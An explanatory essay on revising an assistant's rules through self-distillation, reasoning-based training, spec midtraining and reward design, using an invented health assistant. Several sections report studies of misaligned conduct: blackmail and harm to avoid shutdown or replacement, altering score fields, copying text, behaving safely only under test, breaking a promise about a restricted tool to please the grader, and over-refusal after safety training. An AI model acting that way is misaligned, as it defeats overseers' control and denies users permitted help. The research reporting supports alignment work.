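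The easiest way to use those labels is to show them to the judge as examples. For each new pair, Liu and colleagues' system retrieves similar pairs that people have labelled and adds them to the prompt. It then runs several models repeatedly on the new pair and combines the results across models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. The developer could use 300 of the 400 boundary answers as examples and keep the other 100 to check whether the judge has improved. Near-copies of an answer should stay in the same group, since otherwise the judge could pass the check by copying a label.

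Clinicians could also look for the 180 conflicts that the original judge missed, but a random batch of 100 retained health pairs would contain only four or five. The developer could instead rank the pairs by how much the judge and a reward model disagree, and pay clinicians $1,000 to check the top 100. If they find 20 conflicts, the ranking is better than random selection and they should continue down the list. If they find only four or five, it is no better than chance, and any further money would be better spent on clarifying the rules or writing good answers for the 2,000 pairs that have none.

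## Training from the written rules

An assistant that follows the new rules when they are in its prompt can produce its own training material, so the developer may need no new preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave about ten written principles to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced a second model. A language model then used the principles to choose the better answer from each pair the second model generated, and these choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the final model to models trained on human labels for harmfulness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. One stated aim was to avoid collecting new human labels each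 time the objective changed.

A newer method, self-distillation, copies the effect of the rules into the model's weights token by token. In later work, Anthropic trains models on the reasons for the rules.

### How self-distillation works

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-distillation that starts from only the written rules. It uses two copies of the deployed model, a teacher that receives the rules with each prompt and a student that receives only the prompt. Training changes the student until it answers as the teacher does, and the developer can then leave the rules out.

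The first step is to collect prompts, and nobody has to write answers to them. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, uses the rules to write requests meant to make a model break them. The requests vary in topic, severity and wording.

Many of these prompts are useless, because the model already handles them well or because they make little sense. PolicyAlign therefore scores each prompt $x$ by how much the rules change the answer. The student writes an answer $y_S$, and the teacher writes an answer $y_T$ with the rules in view. The sensitivity score is

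$$s(x) = a(y_S) - a(y_T), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $a(y)$ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns. Suppose someone asks the invented assistant about herbs for insomnia. The student recommends valerian, and its answer averages −0.5. The teacher declines, and the student gives that answer an average of −2.0, so the score is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. For a question about a spreadsheet, the two answers would be nearly the same and the score would be close to 0. PolicyAlign keeps the prompts with the highest scores.

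In the training itself, the student writes a fresh answer $\hat y$ to each prompt. At every token, both copies see the answer so far and give their probabilities for what comes next. The loss adds up the differences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

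where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $C$ is the text of the rules and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. When the student starts to recommend valerian, the teacher's probabilities at that point favour other words, and the update moves the student towards them. A preference pair provides one judgement about a whole answer, whereas this loss provides a correction at every token. The student also practises on its own mistakes, which it would never meet if it only imitated finished answers.

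This formula is called reverse KL because it puts the student first, whereas forward KL puts the teacher first. The choice affects what the student learns when the teacher has several good answers. Suppose the teacher opens its advice on insomnia by recommending a regular bedtime 60% of the time, less screen time 39% of the time and a herbal cure 1% of the time. The table compares two possible students.

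| | Regular bedtime | Less screen time | Herbal cure | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Broad student | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Reverse KL favours the narrow student, while forward KL favours the broad one, even though the broad student suggests a herbal cure in nearly a third of its answers. Wu, Fang and colleagues chose reverse KL because they cared more about stopping the student from doing things the teacher avoids than about reproducing every acceptable answer. As the table also shows, the disadvantage is that the narrow student has almost stopped mentioning screen time, which the rules allow.

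A general safety update took 50 steps of 128 prompts each, or 6,400 student answers of up to 512 tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model used about 10 GPU hours, which would cost $17.50 at the rental price quoted earlier for fine-tuning. After each step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's, so after 50 steps the teacher's original weights make up about 61% of the mixture.

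### What PolicyAlign achieved

The main experiments used rules based on a US government framework for AI risks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success is averaged over four sets of harmful requests. The next column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model fully answered. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Attack success | Compliance with harmless requests | MATH500 |
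|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Rules in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward model that sees the rules | 7.5% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign resisted attacks only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning did. Its main advantage was that it preserved more of the model's mathematical ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. Fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics score by 13 points. Even so, PolicyAlign doubled the share of harmless requests that the model did not fully answer, from 5.6% to 11.2%.

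The trained student also did much better than the same model with the rules in its prompt, even though the student learned from a prompted copy. A likely reason is that jailbreak prompts contain text designed to override instructions, while PolicyAlign trained on requests chosen because the rules strongly affected the answer. The student then probably carried that behaviour over to prompts where the rules would have had less effect without training.

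PolicyAlign outperformed supervised fine-tuning only when it used the sensitivity score to choose training prompts. With the score, the model resisted 87.6% of attacks in the WildJailbreak test and 84.2% in Fortress, compared with 86.3% and 82.2% after supervised fine-tuning. When Wu, Fang and colleagues trained on the same number of randomly chosen prompts, the model resisted 74.1% and 72.0%. Adding prompts also helped, though going from 500 to 1,000 helped more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

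In a separate test, 100 steps of training with rules based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles reduced the average harmfulness of the model's answers from 1.75 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 46.0%. A developer can therefore change how a model handles medical requests with little loss of medical knowledge.

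All the tests used single messages, so they don't show what happens when a user describes their symptoms gradually over a long conversation. The method also assumes that the rules are clear. Wu, Fang and colleagues had to rewrite the official documents as direct instructions before a teacher could use them, and they note that real rules may be long, ambiguous or overlapping.

The bigger gap in the evidence for the invented assistant is that every experiment made the model stricter. The loss does not require this, since a teacher that gives advice where the student refuses would pull the student towards giving advice. But the published results support the ban on remedies much better than they support the new guidance on mental health.

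### When the student becomes too cautious

Other work suggests that self-distillation can make a model's answers less helpful. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, with the same reverse KL loss and a set of safety rules. Judges rated the retrained model's answers safer than the original's in 64.5% of comparisons, but more helpful in only 25%. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and the objections to them, while the retrained model began by refusing.

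Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher, which wrote shorter and more cautious answers when its prompt included safety rules. Reverse KL then led the student to drop the fuller answers that the teacher still sometimes gave. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 45.9%, but safety fell to 50.8%, about where it had started.

PolicyAlign's tests could easily have missed this kind of damage, because they measured whether the model answered a harmless request, not how fully. An assistant that gives one bland sentence about sleep would pass such a test. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the over-cautious model scored 96.6% on a test of compliance with harmless requests, slightly above the original model's 95.0%.

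To remedy this, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher, with the rules in its context, on the original model's ordinary answers and on safe answers rewritten to match that model's style and usual length. The student trained by self-distillation from this teacher had a win rate of 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. The process took roughly 440 GPU hours, compared with about 10 for PolicyAlign's 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer should first check whether the teacher becomes terse without this fine-tuning.

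An easier precaution is to give the teacher different instructions for different prompts. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a text that encouraged refusal when the prompt was harmful and one that encouraged helpfulness when it was harmless. Before any training, they also tested 30 versions of the refusal text by measuring the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which a text turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. In trials with three texts, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, a higher rate led to a safer student in each of three models. If the flip rate were irrelevant, the chance of it ranking the texts correctly in all three models would be about 1 in 216. Three texts are a small sample, but the check needs no training and is worth doing.

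PolicyAlign's supervised baseline imitated answers from a stronger outside model, so its loss in mathematics could have come from copying that model's style. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing self-distillation with fine-tuning on answers that the same model had written under safety instructions. Across five models, self-distillation was 4.0 points better on a combined safety score and 3.0 points better on reasoning, so learning from the student's own attempts has a benefit beyond avoiding another model's style. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transferred safe behaviour between two different 1.7-billion-parameter models and also found that imitating the teacher's finished answers could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training.

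In Fu and colleagues' tests, training still increased over-refusal, even though they used equal parts of forward and reverse KL and gave the teacher a separate text for harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 0.8% of harmless requests before training and 6.2% afterwards, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.2% to 11.9%.

Putting rules in a prompt changes a model's style as well as its decisions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and that 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Much of the training therefore changed the student's punctuation and filler words. The teacher's corrections also became unreliable late in an answer, because a teacher that has to continue a long harmful passage often writes more harmful text instead of correcting it.

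The EOPSA method keeps answers short until the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them, and trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards caution or refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the tokens used per answer from 654 to about 7, and the average safety score rose from 83.5% to 91.2%. The length limit should help with any rule. The token filter would help the invented assistant much less, because it selects words such as "illegal" and "Wait", and good advice about sleep doesn't depend on a few such words.

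### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Self-distillation uses prompts that somebody thought to generate, but a developer cannot list every situation in which a broad fault might appear. Anthropic faced this problem after it tested models in fictional dilemmas in 2025. Claude and models from other companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

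*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for training data that would improve the model's behaviour beyond the test. Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the test and in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

Next they had the model write new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant had already behaved well in the earlier answers, so its behaviour did not improve, but the new answers explained the ethical considerations behind it. Training on them reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

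Finally, they used training data that was unlike the test. In this data, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma. The user asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
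| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, and used about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This second result is stronger evidence because the assessment resembles neither dataset.

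The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. To make the advice data, Claude split the constitution into sections, invented a scenario for each, and drafted and improved the user's message. It then wrote an answer and rewrote it using the relevant section. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Skipping the improvement to the user's message raised the rate only to 2%.

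These results make it likely that explanations help, but they don't isolate the effect. The extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, and the results include no comparison with equally polished answers that gave no reasons. The explanations were part of the visible answer, since the model's private reasoning was switched off in all of this data.

Training on scenarios that resemble the test also makes the test uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained in this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to a particular jailbreak. The invented assistant's ban on remedies is a narrow problem. The line between self-help and treatment is less narrow, because users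 will ask about it in ways that no list of prompts can cover. Training on answers that explain why the assistant does not recommend a dose may generalise better to those questions.

### Training on documents about the specification

A developer can also teach a model about its specification before teaching it how to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss the specification's rules and the reasons for them. The model later learns how to apply the rules from examples of good behaviour.

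In their simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues tested what a model learns from conversations in which an assistant prefers, say, cream cheese to Brie. The preferences could come from valuing things that are cheap and easy to get, or from favouring American products. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each one. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability specification went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

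A model can therefore learn different lessons from the same examples, depending on what it has already learned about the reasons for them. When a specification is revised, for instance, examples in which the invented assistant declines to discuss valerian could teach the model to avoid discussing either unproven treatments or plants in general.

A more realistic experiment used a test in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by causing harm.

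| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are rates of harmful action. The documents totalled 41 million tokens, and models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero with or without the documents, so the method is most useful to a developer who has few good examples.

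Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule as a justification for doing harm 20% of the time. Adding detailed sub-rules lowered this to 12%, while adding explanations of the same total length instead lowered it to 2%. A developer who is rewriting its rules anyway should include the reasons for them, whichever training method it uses.

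Anthropic has trained Claude on similar documents and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Kutasov and colleagues report that a large collection of them reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

PolicyAlign starts from a finished model, and Anthropic's advice data can be added to one as well. Document training in these experiments comes before a model has learned to hold a conversation, so a developer with a deployed model has to repeat every later stage of training. For the invented assistant, that includes preference training on the 100,000 pairs. The 6,000 outdated pairs would bring the old behaviour back unless someone had corrected them, so the developer still needs to fix the data. Document training makes sense when the developer is about to train a new version from a base model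 for other reasons.

A finished model can be trained on documents, though this has drawbacks. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a model to detect risky accounts at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They turned about a hundred sets of rules into a corpus of 70 million tokens, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on it, and then fine-tuned that model to give verdicts. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were risky, the model found 71.3% of the risky accounts, compared with 56.2% without the documents. General documents about fraud, without the company's rules, gave no improvement. On a second test set with a more even mix of risks, the gain from the documents was much smaller, from 78.1% to 79.5%.

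The document stage also weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. That hardly matters for a system that only outputs a verdict, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant.

Wu, Lin and colleagues trained the model only on the logic that changes slowly, such as why a certain behaviour counts as fraud, and kept current priorities and thresholds outside the weights. This approach would suit any developer whose rules change often. The invented assistant could learn in training why unproven treatments are risky, and get the list of products that count as remedies from its prompt.

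### How generated data passes on mistakes

When a model writes training data, its misunderstandings of the rules are passed on to the model trained on that data. These errors can begin with the prompts. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe IBM's software for producing training data from written rules. They warn that a model asked for unsafe examples tends to rely on what its own training treated as unsafe rather than on the developer's rules. For example, a generator that treats chamomile tea as harmless may never write a prompt about it, even if the rules restrict the topic.

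In IBM's software, the developer writes each rule as a list of things an answer must not contain and a list of things it may contain. A model writes requests that would break the rule, and the software removes near-copies. A safeguard model then discards any request that does not conflict with the rule as written, because pairing harmless requests with refusals would teach over-refusal. A model then writes compliant answers, guided by the second list, and the safeguard model checks those too. Some open models had trouble producing malicious requests for certain risks, which Baracaldo and colleagues solved by supplying more examples. They report that models trained successfully on the resulting data but give no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the filtering helps.

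A teacher that misreads the rules is a more serious source of error. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) points out that such a teacher can train the wrong boundary into the student as well as adding noise. A judge model that misreads a rule poses the same danger. PolicyAlign's sensitivity score could make this worse, because a misreading that greatly changes the assistant's answer gets a high score, so the filter would select those prompts for training.

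Automatic checks can have the same fault or introduce new ones. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing preference model to select good answers, the results were worse than with a prompted judge, and they concluded that the preference model judged proper behaviour poorly in those situations. The invented assistant's old reward model would be an even worse filter. It was trained on pairs that ranked refusals above advice about anxiety, so it would reject the best new answers.

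A model can also repeat falsehoods and odd phrases from the generated text it is trained on. Anthropic told its document writers to leave out dates, credentials and details about the outside world, since a model trained on invented facts may later state them as true. In Xiaohongshu's project, the model produced internal rule codes such as "P-0" after the document stage, much as TRACE's model did after learning from generated corrections. In health advice, false claims are more dangerous than odd phrases, and only people who know the subject can reliably catch them.

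### Self-distillation for the invented assistant

The developer should start by writing the new rules as two lists, with reasons and a few borderline examples. Mental health answers may contain everyday habits and ways to find professional help, but must not contain diagnoses or doses. Health answers must not recommend or discuss alternative remedies, but may state briefly that the assistant cannot cover them. The developer has to decide at this stage whether chamomile tea counts as an alternative remedy, because the teacher will otherwise apply its default reading of the rule.

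The developer should next use the 200 test prompts described earlier to measure how strongly the rules affect the teacher. Suppose the assistant refuses 54 of the 60 mental health prompts without the rules, and the rules turn 45 of those refusals into sound advice. The flip rate, defined by analogy with Fu and colleagues' measure, is then 45 out of 60, or 75%. If it were only 20%, the developer should improve the wording before training, because the student would mostly learn to keep refusing. The developer should also compare the length and detail of the advice with the assistant's answers on other topics. If the teacher gives only a bland sentence or two, it needs the kind of preparation that Wen and colleagues used.

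Clinicians should then read a sample of the teacher's answers. If two of them each check the same 200 answers, the 400 judgements cost $4,000 at the rate assumed earlier. This is the most valuable human work in the procedure, because one correction to the rules at this point changes every answer the teacher later influences.

A strong model can now write several thousand prompts, but the developer shouldn't just keep those with the highest sensitivity scores, because the score is an average per token and so favours short teacher answers. In one case, the teacher declines to discuss a remedy in 30 tokens. The student gives the first 10 an average log-probability of −5 and the other 20 an average of −0.5, so the overall average is −2.0. The student's own answer averages −0.5, and the score is the difference, 1.5. In another case, the teacher gives 300 tokens of advice on anxiety where the student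 would have refused. The first 10 tokens again average −5, but the other 290 bring the overall average up to −0.65. Even if the student's refusal has a high average of −0.2, the score is only 0.45. A single ranking would fill the training set with remedy prompts and leave out the mental health prompts, although the change in behaviour is at least as large for them.

The developer can solve this by ranking the prompts for each topic separately. They might keep 600 prompts about mental health, 600 about remedies and 300 that combine the two. Another 500 should cover related requests whose answers must stay the same, such as questions about methods of self-harm, recipes with ginger and ordinary office tasks. For these, the teacher is not given the new rules, so it behaves like the deployed assistant and the loss penalises any drift. A fully frozen teacher, which Fu and colleagues used, is safer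 here because one that follows the student would gradually drift too.

With 100 steps of 128 prompts, the student would write 12,800 answers and see each of the 2,000 prompts about six times. PolicyAlign's limit of 512 tokens leaves room for a few paragraphs of advice. For a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the computing would probably cost less than $50, so the developer can afford to train one version with reverse KL and another with equal parts of forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL suits the ban on remedies. The mixture may preserve a wider range of advice, which clinicians can check by comparing answers from both versions.

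This procedure does not change the preference dataset, so the developer still has to correct or remove the 6,000 outdated pairs before the next round of preference training.

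## Changing the reward signal

After correcting the outdated pairs, the developer can train a reward model on them and use it to score answers nobody has labelled. Suppose the invented assistant writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 health prompts. Having clinicians compare all 120,000 possible pairs of answers would cost $1.2 million at the rate assumed earlier. A reward model trained on the old pairs that are still valid, plus 500 new ones that clinicians label for $5,000, can rank all the answers and then the next batch. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers now repeat this cycle many times, with either a reward model or a judge model scoring each round of new answers.

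A separate reward model can also get more out of the same labels than DPO does. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares the two, starting from the same model and the same preference pairs. The reward model's scores for newly written answers were more accurate than those implied by the DPO-trained model. The experiment used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and treated another model's scores as the truth, so the advantage may differ in a large assistant. The paper also tests training on probabilities that the reward model assigned to the existing pairs, without generating any new answers. This worked about as well as the repeated cycle and cut training time by about 42%.

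A model sometimes learns more from old answers than from new ones it generates itself. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using one preference model to label both so that any difference came from the answers themselves. On a test of general helpfulness, Llama-3-8B gained 9.5 points from its own new answers and 3.1 from the old pairs, while Zephyr-7B gained 5.6 from new answers and 12.7 from old pairs. After a round of training on the old pairs, though, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from new answers and only 3.0 from more training on old ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and can learn from its own answers later.

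The assistant is probably at the later stage for spreadsheets and at the earlier one for mental health, where it has written almost nothing but refusals. This matters because GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If all 16 answers are refusals with the same reward, the group provides no training signal. If the assistant gives advice 10% of the time, 81% of groups will contain at least one answer with advice, but at 1% only 15% will. The developer should therefore use self-distillation or fine-tuning on good examples until the assistant sometimes gives advice, and only then train on the reward.

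### Retraining the reward model on new pairs

The simplest revision is to add new preference pairs and retrain the reward model, but the developer has to delete the outdated pairs first. Suppose 2,000 old pairs rank a refusal above mental health advice, and the developer adds 200 new pairs that rank the advice higher. A reward model that can't distinguish the old prompts from the new ones will learn that advice wins 200 times in 2,200, or 9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, advice then scores 2.3 points below a refusal. Deleting the 2,000 old pairs is much easier than counting every new pair ten times, which would only make the two scores equal.

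Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model from scratch on a corrected set of 100,000 pairs would cost roughly $35, based on the rental price quoted earlier and counting both answers in each pair.

The RLTHF experiments described earlier are the best evidence that a modest number of new labels is enough. In those experiments, human labels for a small share of a dataset made the whole set more accurate and improved the model trained on it. However, they corrected noisy labels under fixed rules, which is easier than training a reward model to reverse a judgement it has already learned.

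Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether the revision worked. A reward model that judged all 94,000 unaffected pairs correctly and all 6,000 affected ones wrongly would score 94%. The developer should separately measure accuracy on the clinicians' boundary cases.

### Adding a term for the new rule

Instead of retraining the reward model, the developer can leave it alone and add a score for the new rule:

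$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + w\,f(x,y)$$

where $f$ measures compliance and $w$ sets its weight. Suppose answer A is a polished reply that recommends valerian, and answer B is a plainer one that declines to discuss it. The main reward favours A by 1.0 and the new term favours B by 0.6. With $w = 1$, A still wins by 0.4. With $w = 2$, the new term favours B by 1.2, and B wins by 0.2. The winner changes at $w \approx 1.67$.

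Small margins like these have large effects. The best solution to the reinforcement learning objective multiplies the original odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is A's lead in reward over B. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 55, while a deficit of 0.2 divides them by about 7.

No single weight suits every prompt. If the main reward scores an answer with a remedy 2.5 points higher on some questions, a weight of 2 will not change the result there. A weight of 5 would, but it would also magnify any mistakes in $f$, such as penalising a recipe that uses ginger. The developer can avoid some of these mistakes by applying the term only to health prompts. An added term can also weaken a useful effect of the main reward, as happened when OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew because the model flattered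 users.

OpenAI used this approach for safety in 2024, under the name rule-based rewards. A language model checked each answer for simple properties, such as whether a refusal was judgemental, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. Tuning the checks required only about 500 hand-labelled answers. The trained model reached an F1 score of 97.1 for safe behaviour without over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

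Some rules need no labels. In 2025 DeepSeek found that its R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning, so it added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance dropped slightly. The assistant's second rule needs a grader that understands the text, because a program that counts words can't decide whether a paragraph about panic attacks has become treatment.

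### A grader that reads the rules

A judge model can replace the reward model. The developer gives it the specification or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and edits that text when the rules change. Reading 5,000 tokens of rules for each of 50,000 answers would cost about $73 at the input price used earlier.

A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divide by the total. Here is a rubric for a question about anxiety:

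| Answer | Offers a helpful habit (3) | Says when to seek help (2) | No diagnosis or dose (4) | No remedies (4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Advice that omits professional help | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
| Refusal that suggests a doctor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.77 |
| Full advice plus valerian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69 |

The refusal scores surprisingly well because an answer that says nothing breaks no prohibition. The new specification treats an unnecessary refusal as a violation, so the developer should give a score of zero to any answer that offers no guidance or breaks a prohibition, and use the weights only to rank the rest.

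In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubrics that a stronger language model had written for each question. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the best version scored up to 28% higher in relative terms than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. Judging answers on separate criteria seems to help even when no person labels the answers.

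Giving the grader the rules can still produce an over-cautious model. In the PolicyAlign comparison, reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules made the model safer but less willing to answer harmless requests. Even so, a grader given the current rules is a better choice than an outdated reward model. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when its existing preference model was worse than a prompted judge at filtering ethical advice.

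Reinforcement learning can also target broad qualities rather than single rules. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. They report that, on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks, the models did better than a baseline trained with the same computing power, including in fields outside the training data.

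In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps, each using 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The effect was much weaker on two other models, so a recipe that worked on one model may not work on a developer's own model. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those two models and that newer models have less room to improve.

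### How training exploits a faulty reward

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained towards such answers. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average. With 1,000 answers, it will be overrated by about 3.2 points. Training on the top-scoring answers therefore teaches the model to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and the problem gets worse as more answers are compared.

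The KL penalty limits how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, which also makes the intended revision harder. If the assistant starts out giving advice in 10% of its answers and refusing in the rest, raising that to 95% with $\beta = 0.1$ requires the reward for advice to be 0.5 points higher than the reward for refusal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference must be 2.6 points. If a developer increases $\beta$ for safety, the assistant may therefore keep refusing.

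*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, studied the shortcuts that models learn in four controlled settings. Some models behaved safely only in situations that resembled a test. Others overstated the correctness of their answers, copied text to raise an automatic score or altered a score field they could access. The ordinary performance score sometimes stayed level or improved while the shortcut spread, so a rising reward does not prove that the assistant has learned the new rule. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned.

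Without criteria for the reward, the same training can produce very different behaviour. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model mark its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria, then used the marks as rewards. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced different personalities. Some versions claimed to have feelings, some produced incoherent text, and one said its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong presents this as a toy project, and no developer would train an assistant this way, but a vague rubric also leaves some room for behaviour to vary like this.

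### Learning to please the grader

A more general shortcut is for the model to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, such a model behaves well and is hard to tell from one that has learned the rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The study used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

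They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented papers, articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, $f$, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the result as

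$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Using two opposed beliefs rules out the simpler explanation that the documents just made $f$ more salient to the model.

In one test, o3 promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On questions of coding style, the model's preference for following the grader over other authorities also tended to grow, while its preferences among those other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

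These were unfinished models, and the released o3 had further training. The trend also varied between tests. But the method passed a sensible check. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour the user, the grader or the developer, and on short coding tasks the method correctly identified which of them each model favoured.

A grader-pleasing assistant might adapt to a revised specification very quickly, because it would only have to learn that the grader now penalises recommending remedies. It would then pass tests that look like training, but might still recommend valerian when it saw no sign of a grader. Penalising the failures that testers find may only teach it more about what the grader checks.

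Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why such traits spread. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

If 10,000 training attempts are spread over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind can earn a reward about 1,000 times, but only about 10 times if the attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds. In both cases, guessing what the grader will reward can succeed in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* found in an earlier toy model that enough task variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

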